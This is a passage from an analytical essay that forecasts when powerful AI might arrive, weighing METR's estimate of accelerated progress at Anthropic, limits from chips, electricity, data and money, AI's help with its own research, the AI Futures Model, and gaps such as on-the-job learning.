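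The two explanations lead to very different dates. If powerful AI was 24 months away, a one-off gain of three months would cut the wait to 21 months, while doubling the pace would cut it to 12.

Newer evidence suggests that the old pace has not returned, although it seemed to have by July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia, it found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since.

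The Mythos jump is too small to explain that difference. Three extra months at the old pace would add about four points, and subtracting those from the latest year leaves 25, still 1.7 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. So the larger run probably accounts for the jump in spring, but something else has been speeding up Anthropic's progress over the full year. METR mainly suspects AI's own help with research, which the next section examines.

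The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic was partly catching up. METR also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

### Chips and memory

Wiblin reports that the number of machines in operation that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. Yet the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by 150% a year. Better chip designs explain part of the difference. Much of the rest comes from factories switching to AI chips from chips for phones, games consoles and ordinary computers, and that switch can't continue once AI chips make up most of the production.

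A rough calculation shows when this might happen. Suppose factory capacity grows by a factor of 1.2 a year and the computing power from each unit of capacity grows by a factor of 1.5, using performance per dollar as a stand-in. Total computing power then grows by a factor of 1.8 a year. For AI computing power to grow by a factor of 2.5, AI's share of production has to grow by a factor of 1.4 a year. If AI has a quarter of the relevant production now, it will have all of it in about four years, at the end of 2030. If it already has half, it will take two years. After that, growth falls to a factor of 1.8 a year unless manufacturers build factories faster.

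Growth in chip sales has slowed from about 6× a year during the surge of 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers are growing very fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the Google-designed chips Broadcom shipped doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Demand is strong enough that the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026.

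Memory matters most for running models, because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But Wiblin expects AI to be taking up a huge fraction of the world's memory and chip production by 2030.

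Training runs also need many chips working together. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If each H100 does $10^{15}$ operations a second and the site runs at 40% of its maximum for 90 days, it can complete a training run of about $4.7 \times 10^{27}$ operations. That is roughly nine times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known run when Epoch AI compiled its figures. If training compute had grown 5× a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would now be at almost exactly this level.

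The next increase in training compute looks harder. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A 90-day run there would use 23 times Grok 4's compute, but staying on trend would require 56 times. To close the gap, a company would have to link several sites, train for longer or use less precise arithmetic. All three are possible, so the shortfall is a reason to expect some slowing rather than a hard limit.

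### Electricity

In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would require networked clusters drawing about five gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's November figures, the largest data centres are close to one gigawatt. Amazon built one of them for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at a cost of $35 billion. It has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, so five gigawatts would take four or five sites of that size.

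Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so companies have already started nearly all of those that will be running by the end of 2027. A single five-gigawatt site by then looks very unlikely. But Anthropic wrote "networked" clusters, and AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A company with several large sites could perhaps reach five gigawatts by connecting them, if it were willing to stop using them to serve customers.

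If power falls short of this projection, that would be mild evidence against the same document's forecast of powerful AI. The evidence would be only mild because training compute matters more than power, and newer chips do more calculation per watt, so compute can stay closer to its trend than electricity does.

### Data

Training compute grows in proportion to parameters times data (see the first section). If developers increase both at the same rate, compute that grows fivefold every year requires $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as much text each year. After four years they need 25 times as much, and the supply of human writing grows far more slowly than that.

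Developers can get around this by having models generate training text, or by using more of their compute for reinforcement learning, which needs checkable tasks instead of text. Globaia reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck in data, compute or algorithms over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the investigation. Data therefore seems unlikely to determine whether powerful AI arrives in 2027. It could matter more by 2030, especially for messy work, where good tasks are expensive to create.

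### Money

Wiblin puts the AI industry's capital spending at about $600 billion in 2026. He estimates that, because chips wear out or become obsolete, the data centres need to bring in about that much each year to give investors a good return. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. At this rate of growth, it would reach $600 billion in about a year.

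Anthropic's finances look healthier than the industry's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, while its annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Finances are tighter at the companies that build the data centres. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

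The longer-term problem is that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year. If that continued from $40 billion, it would reach $640 billion a year in late 2028, $2.6 trillion in late 2029 and $10 trillion in late 2030, about a third of current US GDP. No company could spend that much unless AI had already transformed the economy.

### What a slowdown around 2030 does to a forecast

Chips and money are therefore likely to limit growth at about the same time, and for the same reason. Companies have raised AI's share of chip factory capacity and of investment from very little to a great deal, and neither share can rise that much again. Epoch AI expects present trends to continue through 2030, and Wiblin expects progress to slow after about then unless researchers discover something new.

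Better algorithms might be expected to make up for slower growth in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* explains why they may not. Its model of algorithmic progress is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is the compute that researchers use for experiments, $\lambda$ is how much that compute helps, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If $E$ grows at a steady rate $g_E$, algorithmic efficiency settles into growth at the rate $(\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$. When experimental compute grows half as fast, so eventually do the algorithms.

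If growth in both training and experimental compute fell from 5× a year to 1.8×, effective compute would grow at a little over a third of its former rate. If the time horizon kept its present relationship to effective compute, it would then double every eleven months instead of every four. In the model, compute rather than labour drives research, so it would underestimate progress if automated researchers could find much better ideas without many experiments.

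A slowdown of this kind changes a forecast's later dates more than its median. Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 12% chance of arriving in each year from 2027, if it has not arrived already. The median is mid-2032, and the chance of arrival reaches 90% around the start of 2045. Now suppose the yearly chance drops to 4% after 2030. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is still 40%. The median moves three years, to mid-2035, but the 90% date moves about 30 years, to about 2074.

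This makes it reasonable to think that powerful AI is quite likely to arrive before 2031 but could quite possibly take decades longer. If it hasn't arrived by about 2031 and compute growth has slowed, the scaling argument for expecting it within the next few years will be much weaker, so forecasters who rely on that argument should not simply move their dates back a year at a time.

### Millions of copies

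Amodei's longer definition requires that the computers used for training can run millions of copies of the model at 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that this matches projected cluster sizes by about 2027. The number of copies is the number of tokens that the cluster can generate each second, divided by the number that one copy needs:

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{operations per second} \times \text{utilisation}}{2 \times \text{active parameters}} \div (\text{speed-up} \times \text{human tokens per second})$$

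Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each one the model uses for that token. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces roughly three tokens a second, so a copy running at 10 times human speed needs to generate 30 tokens a second, and one at 100 times needs 300. The favourable case in the table assumes a trillion active parameters and chips that achieve 10% of their maximum speed, while the unfavourable case assumes three trillion and 5%. Companies don't publish active parameter counts or chip utilisation for their best models.

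| Cluster | Assumptions | Tokens per second | Copies at 10× | Copies at 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, now | Favourable | 75 million | 2.5 million | 250,000 |
| Colossus 2, now | Unfavourable | 12.5 million | 420,000 | 42,000 |
| Hyperion, January 2028 | Favourable | 185 million | 6.2 million | 620,000 |
| Hyperion, January 2028 | Unfavourable | 31 million | 1 million | 100,000 |

Amodei's projection holds up fairly well at the low end of his speed range. The largest clusters at the end of 2027 should be able to run between one and six million copies at 10 times human speed. None of the cases gives a million copies at 100 times human speed. In practice there would be even fewer of the faster copies, because chips work less efficiently when they have to answer each user very quickly.

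Speech is a questionable standard for human speed because people think without putting all their thoughts into words, while AI agents write out a lot of reasoning and also have to read files. If an agent needs ten times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, the favourable case for Colossus 2 falls to 250,000 copies at 10 times human speed. That would not meet Amodei's clause, though it would still be many times the number of leading scientists in any field. For comparison, Globaia reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026.

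## Estimating how much AI will speed up AI research

If current trends continue without speeding up, powerful AI will arrive close to 2030 or later. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, AI would reach an 80% success rate in about September 2029 on tasks that take a person a year, and growth in compute will probably slow soon afterwards. Most forecasters who expect powerful AI earlier therefore assume that AI will speed up the research that improves it. The strongest version of this idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same.

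The loop has three stages. AI first writes the code for experiments that people have designed. It then runs the experiments, which includes starting training runs, watching for failures and analysing the results. Finally, it chooses which experiments to run. Progress at each stage brings better models sooner, and better models can do more of the next stage.

Suppose a new generation of models takes four months of research and two months of training, and each generation makes the research 1.5 times faster. The first generation takes six months, the second 4.7, the third 3.8 and the fourth 3.2. All four arrive in under 18 months instead of 24. But the wait can never fall below two months, because the training run doesn't get any shorter. (Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research would add another fixed delay.)

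### Writing the code

The most quoted figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic accepts that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a type of error, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company would probably not have paid someone to spend four years on them.

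Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure is still informative. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's output. In a simple model of this kind, code and all other work contribute equally to research, and output is the square root of their product. Eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research (√8). Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

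A reader of Kwa's article objected that a team might use the extra code to test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. This seems right for at least some of the code. If coding took half of a researcher's time, and every line needed as much thought and discussion as before, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore means people now think less about each line, and the average line probably contributes less to research.

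Company data also can't show what the same engineers would have achieved without AI. A randomised experiment can show this, and METR ran one in 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers were 19% slower when they used AI, although they thought it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

METR started a second experiment to see how newer tools had changed this, but problems with the design made the results unreliable. METR (2026) explains in its February update that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the developers who gain most from AI stay away, the experiment underestimates the average gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who applied, and it couldn't reliably time people who had several agents working at once. Bowley criticises posts that cite the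 new data as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

There is no good controlled estimate of how much the agents of late 2026 speed people up. The 2025 result is out of date as a measure of how much AI helps, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

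Those impressions have become much more favourable. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

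### Running the experiments

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The multiple depends on how inefficient the starting program was, so this result doesn't mean that real training will become 52 times faster. But the comparison with a person is fair, and it shows that Claude is far better than people at improving a program when the goal is fixed and easy to measure.

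Claude agents have also done a complete research project, on how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost $18,000. They proposed and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

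In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But humans had intervened at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

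OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November sequel with the same main title, estimates how often AI agents finish tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that they failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

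A system that completes only 46% of its three-hour tasks can still meet OpenAI's definition of an intern who can do several days' work, because the definition allows human direction and sets no success rate. The 46% figure is more relevant to recursive self-improvement, since a loop that needs a person every few hours can't run much faster than that person can respond.

Spending on agents has grown faster than their success rate. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000. Experiments per researcher were also at a record high in August, but OpenAI points out that its supply of compute had grown too, so better agents may not be the main reason for the record.

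### Choosing the experiments

Anthropic tested models' research judgement on 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged the best model's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

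This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company deliberately selected moments when people had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's choices are poor in a share $d$ of cases, and these two figures apply to poor and strong choices, the model's overall chance of winning is

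$$0.64d + 0.20(1-d)$$

This reaches 50% only when $d$ is 68%. Letting the model decide everything would make the research worse unless researchers choose badly about two-thirds of the time. A model that points out possible detours could still save time if someone can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

OpenAI's data also suggest that people still make most of these choices. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of what its agents wrote in August. On the *TASTE* benchmark, newer models still do about as well as chance at choosing between research proposals.

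Anthropic replies that judgement may matter less than people think. Major new ideas, such as the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does all of this work, a few people could direct far more research. This is plausible for the next year or two. But as AI does more of the routine work, the pace will depend more on what people still have to do, so poor judgement in AI would become a bigger constraint.

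### Has progress itself become faster?

In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate comes from METR's assessment of the company, which the previous section used to judge the Mythos jump. It applies only to well-specified tasks, and its baseline is the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025.

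*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, but did not ask to try those models itself.

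METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's index of capabilities has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most fit the data about equally well. The broader conclusion of "about twice as fast" also rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and METR's team was not unanimous about it.

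METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR's plausible range for the total speedup is 1.3 to 3 times, which would put the speedup from AI alone at 1.24 to 2.6 times.

The share of the increase due to AI is the least certain part. Anthropic's staff don't agree on it, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up by 90% in 2024, when AI could still do very little research, so other causes can produce a similar increase.

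On the other hand, the newest unreleased models have kept up the faster pace, which makes a one-off jump less likely. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. The evidence is good enough to conclude that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but not to tell whether the speed-up is 1.3 times or 2 times.

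Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two. Its threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

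Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen steadily, with no significant speed-up. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

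On November 29, The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He gave no figure, so the October measurements deserve more weight, but his claim and those measurements could both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help might have kept Google's progress steady. Google may also have automated less than Anthropic, which would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers' models.

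### Why ten times faster engineers don't mean ten times faster progress

Greenblatt estimates that if engineers at an AI company became ten times faster, overall progress would be only about 1.7 times faster. A simple serial model, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows how this can happen. Suppose engineering takes up a share $s$ of the time between one advance and the next, and the rest of the work can't start until the engineering is finished. If engineering becomes $k$ times faster, progress speeds up by

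$$S = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

Setting $S$ to 1.7 and $k$ to 10 gives

$$1 - 0.9s = \frac{1}{1.7} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 0.46$$

So Greenblatt's estimate is what the model gives if engineering is about 46% of the work. An advance that used to take 100 days, 46 of them engineering, now takes 54 days plus 4.6. The result is very different if AI speeds up a larger share:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10× faster | Limit if that share takes no time |
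|---|---|---|
| 46% | 1.7× | 1.8× |
| 60% | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |

When AI speeds up only 46% of the work, even making engineering instant would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.7 to 1.8 times. Extending AI's help from 60% to 90% of the work more than doubles the speed-up. Whether AI can take over the other parts of research therefore matters more to a forecast than how fast it writes code. Code review has already become a new bottleneck at Anthropic, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company now also has an automated reviewer, which in a retrospective test would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

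The serial model is probably too pessimistic for large speed-ups, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. In practice, they do more of whatever work has become faster. Another model assumes that progress grows as a fixed power of engineering speed. With a power of 0.23, progress is 1.7 times faster when engineers are ten times faster, as in the serial model, and 2.9 times faster when they are a hundred times faster. The serial model that gives the same 1.7 never exceeds 1.85. Today's data can't distinguish the two models, because they agree at the engineering speeds reported so far.

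### Compute, harder problems and judgement

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the pace of progress, asking how much faster AI must have made researchers if it has doubled that pace.

The first step is needed because researchers improve only the algorithms, while much of the growth in effective compute comes from bigger training runs. If the two contribute equally, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If algorithms contribute two-thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

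The second step concerns experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and faster researchers don't get more chips. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour:

$$\text{progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{compute}}$$

With the same compute, researchers then have to work four to nine times as fast to make the algorithms advance two to three times as fast.

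The last step is to account for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, so the speed-up in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra concludes that the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average.

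The match should carry little weight, because staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack and METR considers the result very loose evidence. Cotra's answer also depends heavily on the square root. Making algorithms advance 2.5 times as fast requires researchers to work four times as fast if labour counts for two-thirds and compute for one-third, but 16 times as fast if those proportions are reversed. A modest increase in the rate of progress can therefore come with a very large change in how people work, and a company may need enormous speed-ups in labour to raise that rate much beyond double.

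Research judgement becomes more valuable when a team can prepare more experiments than it has the compute to run. If faster coding lets a team prepare ten times as many experiments but it has compute for only twice as many, it must discard four out of five. An AI that doubled the share of experiments that taught the team something would be worth as much as doubling the team's compute for experiments. With poor judgement, the team could use its compute on experiments that are easy to code but not worth running.

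A forecaster also has to decide whether the speed-up will last, fade or grow. Suppose powerful AI was four years away in October 2026 at the old pace. (The four years are only an example.)

| Pace from October 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Old pace | October 2030 |
| 1.3 times the old pace | November 2029 |
| Twice the old pace | October 2028 |
| Twice the old pace, then doubling every year | January 2028 |

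METR's range is wide enough to move the date by more than a year, and compounding moves it further. Cotra thinks AI will by default speed researchers up more as it improves, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a less extreme extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's data on automation. In it, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

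METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how far into the future that conclusion applies. A year of faster progress is weak evidence that several more will follow, particularly if each year requires a larger speed-up in labour than the last.

However, careful sceptics have recently been too cautious. In November 2025, Greenblatt argued in a post for Redwood Research that AI would greatly speed up progress only once it had nearly automated engineering completely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that range, although the low end of METR's range just reaches it.

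### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast based on this loop. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company that fully automates its coding in early 2027, then uses its faster research to build AI far beyond human ability within the year. The story describes one possible future, not a median forecast, but many readers took it as a prediction for 2027.

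The group now uses a mathematical model, the AI Futures Model, to calculate dates. Two of its milestones matter most here:

- **Automated Coder.** An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Powerful AI, as Anthropic defined it in 2025, probably falls between the two milestones. It requires much more than coding ability, but it can have gaps that the second milestone doesn't allow.

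The model turns the loop into a calculation that repeats for each point in time. Effective compute determines AI's time horizon, and a longer horizon lets AI do more of the coding. Coding labour and the compute available for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run, while research judgement determines how much it learns from each one. What it learns makes the algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute for the next round of the calculation.

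Users can change the parameters and see how the dates change. Before the first milestone, the most important parameters are how fast the time horizon is doubling now, whether later doublings will be quicker, how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, and how much AI already helps with coding. After that milestone, the dates depend more on how quickly AI's research judgement improves and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

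The project's two main forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, put in different values. When the group introduced the model in December 2025, their medians for an Automated Coder were well after the date in *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved them earlier:

| Source | Date of an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Early 2027 (in the story) |
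| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Late 2029 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Early 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Mid-2030 |

Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The group's reasons included a new version of METR's time horizon data and new models that had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

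At four months per doubling, lowering the figure from three years to one brings the date forward by about six months. One person's impression of one model therefore has a large effect on the result, which depends on a number that nobody can measure.

A rough calculation shows how much the model relies on faster progress. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour in February 2026. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 11 doublings. At four months each, that is 44 months, or until October 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier. Combining medians this way isn't exact, but most of the difference must come from AI's help with research or from doublings that get shorter for some other reason.

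The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* has since moved the dates slightly earlier again. Naam reports that the latest updates still project a singularity (runaway progress beyond human ability) fairly soon, as *AI 2027* did.

### Criticisms of the model

Naam mainly objects that the forecasts don't match what happens inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in *AI 2027* are 111 times those he calculates for OpenAI's internal work and 114 times those for Google's. A factor of 111 is almost seven doublings, which would take more than two years even on the fast trend.

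He considers the reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, so its data would look different. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because it hasn't published comparable figures. He calls on Anthropic to publish them, which seems reasonable given that it expects to reach a threshold for dramatically faster progress.

The AI Futures Project had partly answered Naam's complaint about benchmarks before he made it, by accepting that METR's trend has flaws but still preferring it to other evidence. It also compared *AI 2027* with events, and concluded in early 2026 that an Automated Coder will arrive in 2028 if progress continues at about 65% of the story's pace. The story takes 23 months to reach that point, from April 2025 to March 2027. At 65% of the pace, it would take about 35 months, which gives March 2028. This is a useful check, but it assumes that progress will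 stay at 65% of the story's pace through the part in which research accelerates most.

Another objection is to the option of making each doubling shorter than the last, because the date then depends heavily on when the shortening begins. When Greenblatt assessed Anthropic's forecast, he thought that automating research engineering by the end of 2026 would require a very strong effect of this kind to begin within about two doublings. He argued that such a curve can be made to fit the past data, but only with rather contrived parameters. Users can reduce or remove the effect in the model, but the model gives them no basis for choosing the right setting.

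The group also gives some weight to AI company researchers who expect automated research even sooner than it does. It argues that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt one will arrive by then, so the fact that some do must count slightly in favour. The logic is sound, but these researchers may have read *AI 2027* or relied on the same METR chart, in which case the group is counting some of its evidence twice.

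Greenblatt used *AI 2027* to work out what Anthropic's early window would require. He compressed the scenario's timeline to 60% of its length and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. On that schedule, AI would speed up engineers almost threefold by June 2026. By September, it would speed them up fivefold and complete most of the engineering tasks at an AI company that would take a person many months. By December, it would do virtually all research engineering.

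Anthropic's staff report speed-ups as large as the schedule requires, but the task results fall far short of what it requires. In October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Those tasks may have been harder than the ones Greenblatt had in mind, and Anthropic's models may be better at this work. Still, going from tasks of a few hours to tasks of many months takes eight or nine doublings in task length. At one doubling a month, which is far faster than anyone has measured, that would take until the middle of 2027.

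## Weighing the abilities AI may still lack

The trends in task length, compute and research speed could all continue without producing powerful AI if present systems lack something essential. A missing ability would delay powerful AI only if powerful AI needs it and current methods can neither supply it nor work around it.

Past experience supports both sides. Wiblin notes that people kept predicting that AI progress would stall and that it never did. But Patel (2025) points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that researchers solved general understanding and reasoning, which had once looked sufficient for AGI, and still didn't have AGI.

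### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience, as an employee does. A language model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so what it learns while working stays only in its context (the text it can take into account at once). That information disappears after the session unless the software saves notes.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) considers AI's inability to learn on the job the main reason companies can't use it as staff. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving the next student written notes on the mistakes. However good the notes became, no beginner could play well from them. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His test is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands his tastes and audience as well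 as a human editor would.

When Patel put this to Amodei in February 2026, Amodei replied that two existing kinds of learning may be enough. Broad training gives a model far more knowledge than any person has, so it has less to learn on the job. The model also learns within its context, and a million tokens is as much as a person reads in days or weeks. He said programmers rarely complain that Claude hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code itself records most of what a newcomer needs to know.

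Memory use suggests that both are partly right. A model stores a set of numbers for every token in its context. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* puts this at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an older open model. A million tokens then takes 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. At 2,000 words an hour, a text-based job would need a little under a terabyte, which is feasible. But an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so a video editor would need 320 terabytes for the same 1,000 hours. Newer designs use less memory, but Amodei's argument is still much stronger for jobs that leave a compact written record.

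The alternative is to put the lessons back into the parameters. One method, on-policy self-distillation, uses two copies of a model: a teacher that has the record of a long work session in its context, and a student that doesn't. The student attempts a task, and training moves its probability for each token closer to the teacher's. This requires no automatic check of the result, but the student will also copy any wrong lessons the teacher has drawn from the session. So far, products that learn from use have learned one narrow skill from a huge number of people. The code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor, for example, learns from over 400 million requests a day.

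Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay, argued that the gap is one of degree. People learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but both are improving. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would learn on the job much as people do by the end of 2028. Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning by early 2028. In December 2025, Patel still thought human-level learning on the job might take five to ten years.

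Anthropic's forecast can come true even if AI can't keep improving at one job over months, because the company's 2025 definition requires weeks of independent work but not that kind of improvement. The lack of this ability is a better argument against forecasts that AI will soon replace most office staff.

### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who becomes an excellent competitive programmer by practising for 10,000 hours. He thought a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. He expected it to take five to 20 years to develop AI that learns as well as a person. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, so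 he gives little weight to a high score that took enormous practice.

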